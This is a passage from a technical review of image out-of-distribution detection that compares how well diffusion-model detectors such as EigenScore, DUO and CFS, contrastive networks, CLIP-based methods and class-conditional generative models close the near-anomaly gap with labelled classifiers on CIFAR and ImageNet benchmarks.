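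The unlabelled features contain much of the information needed, despite their low score of 0.586. When Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on those features, using three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images as examples of anomalies, it scored 0.859 on the rest. With features from the labelled network, it scored 0.890. Labels therefore add 0.031 when the detector has seen examples of the anomalies and 0.157 when it has not. On this pair, labels seem to help mainly by arranging the features so that a simple distance measure can detect the anomalies.

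Yang and colleagues found a similar gap on held-out classes. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier scored 0.853 and a contrastive network 0.776. On CIFAR-100, the best scores were 0.783 and 0.702, respectively. The CIFAR-10 results varied a lot with the choice of held-out classes, but the advantage of labels was about 0.08 on both datasets.

### When the unlabelled task ignores the class

Contrastive training did much worse on the other datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. The table adds their results for discriminative networks trained without labels to those already given for a diffusion model and a classifier.

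| ID data | Diffusion, masked regions | Predicting rotations | Contrastive | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.547 | 0.466 | 0.550 | 0.708 |
| Car models | 0.538 | 0.507 | 0.527 | 0.692 |
| Foods | 0.529 | 0.507 | 0.644 | 0.788 |

On faces and cars, the contrastive network was no better than the diffusion model. A network can match two altered copies of a face by recognising the person, so the task hardly requires it to learn the position of the mouth and eyebrows. Heatmaps fit this explanation, since they show that the contrastive network's features did not respond strongly to the mouth and eyebrows.

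Yang and colleagues call the problem label blindness and prove an extreme form of it. Suppose an image x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the answer y₁ to the unlabelled task depends only on x₁. In their model, training minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term penalises everything the features z retain about the image, and the second rewards whatever helps with the task. Retaining information about x₂ raises the first term without improving the second, so the best features contain none. If the class depends only on x₂, no score computed from these features can detect a new class. Choosing different ID classes does not help either, because selecting images by x₂ leaves the distribution of x₁ unchanged.

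Real networks rarely discard all irrelevant information, and a photograph of a face shows more than the person's identity and expression. Yang and colleagues therefore expect detection to be poor but not impossible when the class is nearly independent of the task. The same argument applies to classifiers, which can discard information that does not separate the known classes.

The paper's proof applies less well to generative models, although the paper treats them in the same way. The proof makes an exception for tasks that leave nothing to compress, and an exact density model has such a task because it must account for the whole image. The diffusion model's poor detection results on faces and cars are better explained by its anomaly score, which mixes the difference in class with every other difference in the picture.

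Label blindness does not always matter. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know whether a patient has any disease does not need a detector to tell a new disease from the known ones.

### Masked image modelling

Masked image modelling, like contrastive training, learns features without labels. The network is given an image with many patches hidden and predicts their contents. The method is an intermediate case because a detector can apply a Mahalanobis distance to the network's features, but the training task is closer to a generative model's than to a classifier's.

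MOOD, a detector published in 2023, became the best-known argument that reconstructing masked images gives better features for detection than classification does. But on multi-class data, MOOD also uses labels. After masked pretraining, the network trains on the class labels of ImageNet-21k and then on those of the ID data. Its results show that masked pretraining is a good start for a classifier, but they cannot show that reconstruction replaces labels.

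The same applies to EVA02-L, the transformer that did well in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. It uses ImageNet labels and also depends indirectly on captions, because in its masked training stage it learns to predict the features of an image-text model trained on captions.

LMD's weak result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 also doesn't show whether masked training can replace class labels, because LMD scores images by reconstruction error, not by the network's features. A fair test would use masked training on CIFAR-10 alone, then compute feature distances without any labels.

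### Large pretrained encoders

By 2026, a user without labels no longer has to train a network on the ID data. They can take features from an encoder pretrained on a very large collection and score each image by its distance to the ID images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* obtained its AUROC of 0.943 this way, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. The unlabelled network that Du and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 alone scored 0.586 on the same pair. Pretraining can therefore make up for missing ID labels, but the two results also differ in the amount of data and the size of the network.

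Unlabelled pretraining data can also reflect human choices. DINOv2's training images have no labels, for example, but its creators gathered many of them by searching for images similar to those in ImageNet and other curated datasets. An encoder trained on them may therefore have already seen images like the supposed anomalies, much like a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels. This isn't a drawback for someone who just wants a working detector.

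Image-text encoders are trained with more direct supervision. CLIP, the best known, consists of one network for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar features. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how detectors use CLIP. The simplest compares an image with the names of the ID classes and flags it if none fits well. This requires no labelled ID images, but someone still has to name the classes.

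NegLabel, a stronger method, also compares the image with a long list of other words, chosen from the dictionary-like database WordNet because they lie outside the ID classes. Written so that higher means more anomalous, its score is

S(x) = sim(x, other words) / [sim(x, ID names) + sim(x, other words)]

where each term adds up the similarities between the image and the words in that list. For a detector with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the list of other words could easily include "camel". The detector would then recognise a camel because it had the right name available, which is a very different task from noticing that an unnamed animal is new. Even so, Li, Jiang and colleagues report that anomalies close to the ID data often match an ID name better than any of the other words.

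Their own remedy, SynOOD, creates artificial near anomalies. A language model lists the things in an ID photograph other than its main object, such as the bamboo around a panda. An image generator then gradually replaces the panda with these things, guided by the energy score of an ordinary classifier, and SynOOD fine-tunes CLIP's features on the resulting images. This method also depends on class labels, because the classifier was trained on them and the method selects its ID images class by class.

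Yang and colleagues showed how much such a detector can depend on its captions. They tested CLIPN on their held-out classes without training it on the ID data. CLIPN adapts CLIP to recognise when an image does not match a class name. The best of its three scores reached 0.811 on car models and 0.849 on foods, well above the classifier trained with ID labels. On facial expressions, none of the three exceeded 0.587.

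They traced the difference to the captioned web images in CLIPN's pretraining data. Many of the captions name the make and model of a car, and their pictures look like those in the test. Pictures with "angry" in the caption often contain no face, and one shows a fist. This explanation is plausible but rests on examples. A stronger test would be to remove the car captions, retrain the model and check whether its advantage on cars disappears.

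The table sums up what each approach uses in place of labelled ID images.

| Detector | Information from people |
|---|---|
| Contrastive network trained on ID images | Choice of alterations |
| Masked model as used in MOOD | ImageNet-21k labels, and usually ID labels |
| DINOv2 features | Curated images, which may show the anomalies |
| CLIP with ID names | Captions and the names of the ID classes |
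| NegLabel | Captions, ID names and possible names of anomalies |

### How much of the gap comes from labels?

The comparison by Du and colleagues comes closest to removing only the labels. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their network scores 0.089 higher with labels than without. DiffPath, with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, scores 0.604 on this pair, which is 0.305 below the labelled network. Labels would then account for about 29 per cent of the gap. With the figures from *CSI*, they would account for only about 9 per cent.

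The rest of the gap remains when neither side has labels, but not all of it comes from discriminative versus generative training. The contrastive networks also use different architectures and scores, and people chose their alterations. The choice of generative model matters too. Without labels, the improved energy-based model scores 0.83 on this pair, slightly more than the 0.820 of the unlabelled network in Du and colleagues' test. Unlabelled CSI still beats the energy-based model by 0.06.

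Labels account for a different share of the gap between the diffusion model and the classifier when classes are fine-grained. In Yang and colleagues' tests, they account for a little over half of the gap on foods. They account for practically all of it on faces and cars, because contrastive training does no better than the diffusion model there. These figures are rougher than those for CIFAR because the classifier and the contrastive network used different scores.

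Unlabelled training comes close to replacing labels on CIFAR-10, where recognising an altered copy of a picture requires many of the features that distinguish a horse from a camel. It fails when the model can match copies using features unrelated to the class. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small number of labelled images might correct this, but they did not test how many were needed.

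## Do the internal features of diffusion models close the gap?

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, most scores computed from diffusion models have an AUROC of about 0.6 or less. The models may not have learned what distinguishes the two sets, in which case no score computed from them could separate the sets. Or they may have learned the difference, but likelihood and reconstruction error don't reflect it.

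Three recent detectors help answer this question because they use ordinary diffusion models trained without labels and change only how they score an image. EigenScore (October 2025) and DUO (November 2026) measure how strongly the denoiser reacts to small changes in its input, and both reach about 0.88 on this pair. Canonical Feature Snapshots, or CFS (May 2026), compares the denoiser's inner activations with those of ID images and gains much less.

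### Measuring the denoiser's uncertainty

The ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. Reconstruction error measures how far this average is from the original input, while EigenScore measures how widely the possible clean images spread around that average.

The posterior covariance describes this spread. Each of its eigenvalues is the variance of the possible clean images along one direction, so the largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which the denoiser is least certain. If x_t = x + σz, where z is random noise and σ its strength, the posterior covariance follows from the denoiser D:

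Cov(x | x_t) = σ² · ∂D(x_t)/∂x_t

The derivative is the denoiser's Jacobian, which measures how each output value changes with each input value. Strong sensitivity indicates uncertainty, because when two explanations of a noisy image are almost equally likely, a small change in the image can shift which one is more likely and change the output a lot.

For a CIFAR image, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. *EigenScore* finds its leading eigenvalues without computing the whole matrix:

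1. Add noise to the image and choose three random directions v.
2. Move the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, run the denoiser on both versions, and compute [D(x_t + cv) − D(x_t − cv)] / 2c, where c is a small step.
3. Make the three results perpendicular to one another, use them as the new directions, and repeat. Each round turns them further towards the directions of strongest response.
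4. Multiply the size of each final response by σ² to get an eigenvalue.

The detector sums the three eigenvalues and repeats the procedure for 20 noise patterns at each of several noise levels. It then rescales the result at each level by the mean and standard deviation for ID images, and adds the rescaled results. Javid and colleagues report that this takes 7,000 network runs and 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 197 runs and 0.28 seconds for DUO.

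### Why uncertainty can work where reconstruction fails

The earlier example of ID data on two parallel sheets, at +m and −m, shows what the posterior covariance adds. The anomalies lie midway between the sheets, at 0. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of m. If a noisy input falls exactly at 0, both sheets are equally likely, and the variance between them is m². If it falls at +m, the nearer sheet has a probability of 0.88, and the variance drops to 0.42 m². Averaging over the noise gives:

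| | Average squared error | Average posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 0.45 m² | 0.45 m² |
| Anomalies at 0 | 0.39 m² | 0.61 m² |

The anomalies look more normal when scored by the denoiser's error, but less normal when scored by the same denoiser's uncertainty. Javid and colleagues prove that in this model the average posterior variance is higher for the anomalies at every noise level.

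The example also shows how a model could learn something like classes without labels. To restore a noisy input, the ideal denoiser has to work out which sheet it probably came from. For an input at position s, the probability of the positive sheet is

1 / (1 + exp(−2ms/σ²))

which has the same form as the output of a two-class classifier. If the ID images form clusters that match their classes, denoising them therefore involves a kind of unlabelled classification. Real images may cluster by background or colour instead, so this is a possible explanation for the good results and not an established one.

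Posterior variance also shares a weakness with the maximum softmax probability. For an anomaly beyond one of the sheets, at 3m, there is little uncertainty about which sheet is nearer. The anomaly's average posterior variance is only 0.05 m², so it looks more normal than the ID data. Reconstruction error would catch it easily, because the denoiser moves it back towards the sheet at m. This is a good reason to combine the two measures, as DUO does.

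The theory in *EigenScore* is weaker than its experiments. It justifies the score by equating posterior variance with denoising error, but the two are equal on average only for ID inputs, as in the first row of the table. *EigenScore* also wrongly claims that all eigenvalues approach σ² as the noise grows. If the ID data follow N(0, 1), the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1. Javid and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussians, the posterior covariance instead approaches the covariance of the ID data as a whole.

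The advice to avoid high noise still holds, because in the high-noise limit the covariance no longer depends on the input. In the *EigenScore* experiments, increasing the number of noise levels from five to ten lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.869 to 0.819. The eigenvalues also worked better than the denoising error they were meant to represent, averaging 0.834 against 0.652 over twelve pairs of datasets. The largest eigenvalue alone scored 0.840, slightly better than the sum of three.

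### Comparing activations with those of normal images

CFS uses the inner activations themselves. Most diffusion denoisers are U-Nets, in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder expands it back to full size. CFS adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and records the activations of one deep encoder block and one late decoder block. It reduces each channel of activations to a mean and a standard deviation over all positions in the image. For the D numbers z_j from one block, the score is

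s(x) = (1/D) Σ_j (z_j − μ_j)² / v_j

where μ_j and v_j are the mean and variance of z_j over the ID training images. The final score averages the two blocks. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, with one centre for all the ID data and no allowance for correlations between features.

Rouzoumka and colleagues choose the blocks without using anomalies. They look for activations that vary a lot between ID images but little between noisy copies of the same image. On their twelve pairs of datasets, with every detector built on the same models, CFS averages up to 0.916 and the best earlier detector 0.796. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the gain is smaller:

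| Detector | Step-numbered model | Continuous-noise model |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.538 | 0.568 |
| DiffPath | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| MSMA | 0.579 | 0.606 |
| CFS, encoder and decoder | 0.635 | 0.665 |
| CFS, decoder only | 0.687 | 0.697 |

These models were trained on CIFAR-10. CFS scores between 0.602 and 0.618 with models trained on celebrity faces. None of these tests use CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data.

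Adding the encoder lowers the score. Rouzoumka and colleagues prove that a second block cannot reduce the separation between ID data and anomalies, but their proof assumes Gaussian features and a full Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. CFS instead averages the two blocks, so a less informative encoder can weaken the decoder's signal.

CFS does poorly even on far anomalies when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. On celebrity faces, it scores only between 0.451 and 0.540 with the CIFAR-10 models. This may be because CFS uses a single centre. Animals and vehicles differ so much that many ID images lie far from their average, and an anomaly may lie closer to it.

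Rouzoumka and colleagues tested other scores on the same activations. With the continuous-noise model, the nearest-neighbour distance raised the average over all pairs from 0.916 to 0.950. A mixture of Gaussians, which has several centres, averaged 0.912. Using a single centre may therefore matter less than assuming that features follow Gaussian distributions, an assumption Sun and colleagues had found false for classifier features.

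They do not report the nearest-neighbour score for each pair, but their averages imply a minimum for CIFAR-100. For each of the three ID datasets, they take the AUROC on the hardest set of anomalies, and these three values average 0.904. Even if the other two datasets had perfect scores, the hardest set for CIFAR-10 would have an AUROC of at least

3 × 0.904 − 2 = 0.71

CIFAR-100 is one of the anomaly sets for CIFAR-10, so the AUROC for detecting it is also at least 0.71, up from 0.665. Some of the original shortfall therefore came from how CFS scored the activations.

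Results on ImageNet are less encouraging. Rouzoumka and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with ImageNet-200 and then ImageNet-1K as the ID data. CFS clearly beat MSMA and DiffPath on photographs of textures, but NINCO and especially SSB-hard remained difficult for every diffusion detector. This fits poorly with the 0.845 that Heng and colleagues reported for DiffPath on ImageNet-200 with the same near-OOD sets. The two studies implemented DiffPath differently, and Rouzoumka and colleagues took both their reference images and ID test images from ImageNet's validation set. Still, their result is another reason to doubt that diffusion models have caught up with classifiers on ImageNet.

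### Modelling density over learned features

If the features are independent and Gaussian, the CFS score for one block is the negative log-density of that block's features, apart from constants. CFS therefore resembles the original likelihood approach, but it models a few hundred or a few thousand learned features instead of raw pixels.

Others have taken the same approach. Rouzoumka and colleagues cite two 2025 papers to support modelling learned representations instead of pixel likelihoods: Ding and colleagues' *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* and Järve and colleagues' *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also list a score of 0.875 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, level with EigenScore and DUO, for one version of DLSR, a 2024 detector that trains an extra module to reconstruct features.

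A density model over features can succeed because the features already leave out much of the irrelevant detail, which is also why a Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features can work. But if the features come from a network trained on class labels, a good result shows only that the density model can use label-trained features. A test of whether generative training can replace labels needs features from a model trained without labels, as in CFS.

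### Adding sensitivity to reconstruction error

Like EigenScore, DUO measures sensitivity, but it does so at an inner layer, as CFS does. A small example from Javid and colleagues shows why a feature's sensitivity can reveal an anomaly that its value cannot. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anomalies between 2 and 2.5. A feature equals x on the ID range and 2(x − 2) on the anomalous range. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, so no detector can use them to tell the groups apart. But a small change in the input changes the feature by the same amount as the input for ID inputs, and by twice as much for anomalies.

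To measure this in a real denoiser, DUO adds noise to the image and then moves it by δ = 0.1 in both directions along each of 32 random unit vectors v_j. At one decoder layer, with activations φ, it records

r_j = [φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)] / 2δ

DUO puts the products r_i · r_j in a 32-by-32 matrix and sums the three largest eigenvalues, which capture the strongest patterns of response. Summing all 32 eigenvalues instead lowers its average AUROC over twelve pairs of datasets from 0.897 to 0.862.

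DUO chooses its settings using 500 ID images. It rotates or flips these images and picks the decoder layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It then keeps the three of five candidate noise levels at which the sensitivity of unaltered ID images varies least relative to its mean. The layer test assumes that the ID images have a right way up, much like the rotation task in *CSI*.

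The final score combines reconstruction error with sensitivity:

S(x) = γ · z_R(x) + (1 − γ) · z_J(x)

Here z_R is the reconstruction error and z_J is the sensitivity, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images. The weight γ also comes from the rotated and flipped images. It is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.32 for CIFAR-100, so sensitivity gets more weight than reconstruction error for both.

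Javid and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

| Score | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.704 |
| Sensitivity alone | 0.861 | 0.633 | 0.856 |
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.630 | 0.887 |
| DUO's chosen weights | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the usual scores miss information the model has learned. Both use the same denoiser, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, but sensitivity raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.601 to 0.861. The two CIFAR sets have the same image size and origin, so differences in resizing cannot explain the gain.

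Adding reconstruction error to sensitivity helps little on the near pairs, but it helps more when house numbers are the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, for example, it raises the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995.

Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity at inner layers because later layers may weaken or cancel a useful response before it reaches the output. Their tests support this, since middle layers generally did better than the output when they applied the same method to each. But EigenScore matches DUO on both CIFAR pairs by examining only the output, using about 35 times as many network runs. Near-OOD detection seems to improve mainly because these detectors measure sensitivity, and measuring it at an inner layer may mostly reduce the number of network runs needed.

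### How close do they come to classifiers?

The next table compares the diffusion detectors with networks trained to tell images apart. The diffusion results come from Javid and colleagues, the contrastive results from Du and colleagues, and the transformer results from Fort and colleagues.

| Detector | Class labels | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
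| DiffPath | No | 0.554 | 0.475 |
| LMD | No | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| DDPM-OOD | No | 0.618 | 0.462 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | No | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| Contrastive ResNet-18 | No | 0.820 | 0.586 |
| Contrastive ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.909 | 0.743 |
| ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Yes | 0.984 | 0.955 |

EigenScore and DUO beat the unlabelled contrastive network on both pairs but trail the labelled one. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DUO is 0.033 below the labelled network, while DDPM-OOD, the best of the earlier diffusion detectors in the table, is 0.291 below it. Both new detectors beat the 0.858 that *CSI* reports for an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability, though unlabelled CSI reaches 0.892. So most of the gap on this pair closes without labels, pretraining or discriminative training.

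The gap remains larger with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. DUO is 0.086 below the labelled contrastive network and about 0.3 below the pretrained transformer, which had probably seen objects like the anomalies. A user who wants the best detector and can use a pretrained encoder still has little reason to choose a diffusion model for this task.

### Why might more ID classes make detection harder?

Swapping the ID data and the anomalies lowers the AUROC by 0.238 for EigenScore and by 0.219 for DUO. The AUROC also falls for models that don't use diffusion, by 0.234 for the unlabelled contrastive network and by 0.166 for the labelled one.

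For a mixture of several classes or clusters, Javid and colleagues split the posterior covariance into two parts:

Cov(x | x_t) = Σ_k ρ_k V_k + Σ_k ρ_k (m_k − D)(m_k − D)ᵀ

Here ρ_k is the probability that the noisy input came from cluster k, m_k and V_k are the mean and covariance of the possible clean images if it did, and D is the denoiser's output. The first sum measures uncertainty within each cluster, and the second measures disagreement between clusters.

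When the ID data contain many similar classes, the second sum can be large for ID images as well. CIFAR-100 has classes for maple, oak and willow trees, and a noisy picture of one could easily be a picture of another. If the denoiser is uncertain about ID images, its uncertainty about an anomaly stands out less. With many classes, a new object is also more likely to resemble a known one. CIFAR-10's trucks resemble CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, and its dogs resemble CIFAR-100's wolves and foxes.

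DUO's calibration gives some indirect support. Rotating and flipping ID images raised the sensitivity score by an average of 2.63 standard deviations for the CIFAR-10 model but only 1.27 for the CIFAR-100 model. The CIFAR-100 model's score therefore responds less to an obvious change in the input. However, the images may explain some of this difference, because CIFAR-100 includes oranges, plates and bowls, which look much the same upside down.

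A similar asymmetry appears in recordings of simulated robots. Javid and colleagues applied DUO to models trained on movements at different levels of skill. When the ID data came from a medium-skill controller, DUO detected a more varied collection of movements with AUROCs from 0.869 to 0.991 across three robots. When the roles were swapped, the AUROCs fell to between 0.513 and 0.579. But the medium-skill movements resembled part of the varied collection, so the two distributions may overlap far more than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do.

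The amount of data per class is another possible cause. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 only 500. The pretrained transformer loses only 0.029 when the datasets swap roles, which suggests that better features can overcome much of the difficulty. However, this result does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of familiarity with the anomalies.

Training diffusion models on 10, 30 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100 could separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of data per class. One series of models would keep the total number of images fixed, another would keep the number per class fixed, and both would be tested on the same anomalies. The result would matter for ImageNet, where the ID data have up to a thousand classes. DUO's only published ImageNet tests use far anomalies, on which it had AUROCs of 0.952 for house numbers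 and 0.813 for textures.

We also don't know whether the CIFAR-100 diffusion model lacks the information needed to detect near anomalies or whether DUO and EigenScore fail to extract it. Training a linear classifier on the model's activations with examples of the anomalies, as Du and colleagues did for contrastive features, would show how much a better score could improve detection.

### How strong is the evidence?

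Javid and colleagues test each pair on 500 ID images and 500 anomalies. The standard error is about 0.011 for an AUROC near 0.88 and about 0.017 for one near 0.65, so chance cannot explain a rise from 0.60 to 0.88. But the differences between EigenScore and DUO, 0.004 on one CIFAR pair and 0.015 on the other, are too small to rank them.

EigenScore's tuning is a more serious concern. For each pair of datasets, *EigenScore* uses a validation set that includes 500 of the anomalies to choose the noise levels and how to combine noise patterns. The detector is unsupervised in that it uses no class labels, but its headline results rely on examples of the anomalies it has to detect.

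| ID data | Anomalies | Tuned for each pair | One fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.869 | 0.834 |

The tuning makes little difference on the two near pairs, so those results mostly hold, but it makes a large difference on CIFAR-100 against faces, where the fixed setting does worse than guessing. DUO avoids this problem by using only ID images to choose its settings. When Javid and colleagues used face photographs to help choose DUO's layer and noise levels, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.876 to 0.898 but fell slightly on the reverse pair.

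The ID test images also need to be new to the model. A denoiser might be less uncertain about images it trained on, and its uncertainty would then separate those images from any others, anomalous or not. Javid and colleagues use the official training and test splits and keep separate images for calibration and testing. *EigenScore* also trains on the official training split and keeps its validation and test images separate, but it does not state that the ID test images come from the official test split.

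A direct check would treat unseen CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies and the usual in-distribution test images as normal. The AUROC should be 0.5. The complexity-corrected likelihood of Serrà and colleagues failed this check.

EigenScore's results still lack independent confirmation. *DUO*, by Javid and colleagues, lists slightly lower figures for EigenScore than the October 2025 paper, 0.880 and 0.642 on the CIFAR pairs, but Shirin Shoushtari, the lead author of *EigenScore*, is also an author of *DUO*. Rouzoumka and colleagues give the same figures as *DUO* for all nine pairs that both papers include and say they took them from earlier work. The figures probably come from a later version of *EigenScore*, not from two new experiments.

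Rouzoumka and colleagues left EigenScore out of their controlled comparison because rerunning it took a lot of computation and some publicly released models did not give reliable results. DUO's similar AUROC partly supports EigenScore's result, since DUO measures sensitivity in a different place and by a different procedure. But the two teams share a member, and the denoisers use the same training framework and data splits.

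The choice of version also affects the published ranking. Over the four near-OOD pairs that include TinyImageNet, *DUO* reports an average of 0.835 for its own detector and 0.794 for EigenScore, whereas the original *EigenScore* paper reports 0.849 with tuning. Most of that difference comes from TinyImageNet, where resizing may affect the scores. A rerun by another group on all 10,000 test images in each CIFAR set would reduce the standard error of a score near 0.88 to about 0.0025, enough to tell whether either detector matches an ordinary classifier.

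## What changes when a generative model gets labels or a reference model?

Unlike classifiers, most of the generative detectors compared so far model the images themselves and train without labels. Either difference could explain why they do worse on near anomalies. A class-conditional generative model separates the two differences because it models the images but trains with labels.

The best possible score is the ratio q(x)/p(x), but a generative model of the ID data estimates only p(x), so a detector built on it can lack q(x) as well as labels. A second, broader generative model can stand in for q(x), and this reference model needs no class labels.

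### From p(x|y) to a classifier

A class-conditional generative model learns p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class. Bayes' rule turns it into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c)

where p(y) is how common class y is. With a diffusion model, the procedure is to add noise to the image, give the denoiser each class label in turn, and choose the label with the lowest average error. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that this can be expensive, because the model has to run several times for every class. With 200 classes and 50 noisy copies of each image, it takes 10,000 runs.

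Such a model provides two natural anomaly scores: the density p(x), which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the highest class probability, as in an ordinary classifier.

Labels cannot improve an exact density. If p(x|y) is exact for every class, the weighted sum over classes is the same p(x) that an exact unconditional model gives. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, the AUROC of the exact likelihood would therefore stay at 0.53. Labels can improve p(x) as an anomaly score only by changing what an imperfect model learns.

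The class probability is more promising because it is a ratio. Any detail that is equally likely in all classes multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. But evidence of novelty can cancel too. Suppose an image has log-likelihoods of −7,400 for "horse" and −7,405 for "deer", and lower ones for the other classes. If the classes are equally common, the probability of "horse" is about 0.993. A second image with log-likelihoods of −9,000 and −9,005 gets the same probability, although it fits both classes far worse.

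### Class-conditional flows and blended images

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether labels make a flow reject ambiguous images. It used a version of Glow that transforms each class into its own Gaussian distribution. Trained on CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood alone, the model classified only 56.8 per cent of images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent but slightly worsened the density model, from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

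Accuracy is low for the same reason that unconditional likelihoods fail: the class accounts for only 3.3 bits per image. Even to give the correct class a probability of 99.999 per cent, the model only has to encode the image in about 20 fewer bits, out of roughly 10,800, under that class than under any other. Fetaya and colleagues found that an image paired with the wrong label therefore did not stand out as an outlier.

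They then blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes by averaging their pixels in varying proportions. The model accepted every blend from 1,179 pairs, at a threshold that rejected 21 per cent of real test images. On average, it assigned the blends a slightly higher likelihood than real images. Lower contrast may partly explain this, because averaging two images pulls their pixels towards grey, which Nalisnick and colleagues had shown raises the likelihood. Pixel blends are also unlike any natural new class.

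A model of handwritten digits did much better, accepting every blend between the two digits in only 0.5 per cent of 1,487 pairs. To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the digits' black backgrounds with grey CIFAR-10 pictures. The new model still classified 98 per cent of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods no longer dropped for blends. The classification task was as easy as before, so the failure came from the large amount of detail unrelated to the class.

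### A classifier that is also a density model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from a classifier and added a density. If f_c(x) is the classifier's logit for class c, they define

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

p(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where Z is the normalising constant, as in other energy-based models. Dividing the first line by the second gives the usual softmax. The negative logarithm of the second is, apart from a constant, the energy score that detectors compute from ordinary classifiers.

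An ordinary classifier leaves this density undetermined, because adding the same number to every logit of an image changes p(x) but not the softmax. Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model, JEM, fixes it by training on both parts of

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first part is the usual classification loss, and the second is trained with contrastive divergence. When the objective was split into p(x|y) and p(y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9 to 30.1 per cent.

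The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. In the last column, an image counts as anomalous if small changes to its pixels change the log-density a lot.

| Model | Density | Highest class probability | Sensitivity of the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, unconditional | 0.55 | – | 0.46 |
| Glow, class-conditional | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| IGEBM | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
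| JEM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary classifier | – | 0.85 | – |

Labels did not improve Glow's density as an anomaly score, but they did make a class probability available. That probability worked better than the density, though still much worse than the ordinary classifier's. Part of this gap is probably due to Glow being a weak classifier, since Grathwohl and colleagues list a Glow hybrid with only 67.6 per cent accuracy.

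JEM's class probability scores 0.87, about the same as the classifier, so being generative did not prevent good detection. The density from the same network scores 0.67. The sensitivity score closes most of the gap between the two, as sensitivity later did for diffusion models. However, JEM's training regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings.

### Class-conditional diffusion models

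Few studies have directly tested newer class-conditional models on near-OOD detection. The most useful test comes from Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a diffusion model to run with or without a class label, using the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead of images, and tested it on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

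| Near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no class label | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Likelihood, with class label | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.500 |
| Comparison of denoising errors between classes | 0.877 | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| Temperature scaling on the same ResNet-18 | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.837 |

Conditioning the likelihood on a class barely changed detection on the CIFAR sets and made it slightly worse on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.709 on ImageNet-200, which supports the view that the diffusion model estimated the density poorly.

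The detector in the third row uses the labels to compare classes. It takes the ResNet's five most probable classes, adds heavy noise to the features, and measures the denoising error under each label. A softmax turns the errors into weights, and the detector accepts the image if one class clearly fits best. This raised the AUROC on ImageNet-200 to 0.809 with the same diffusion model. Comparing classes therefore seems to matter more than conditioning on them, although the new score also uses only the highest noise level, which may explain part of the gain.

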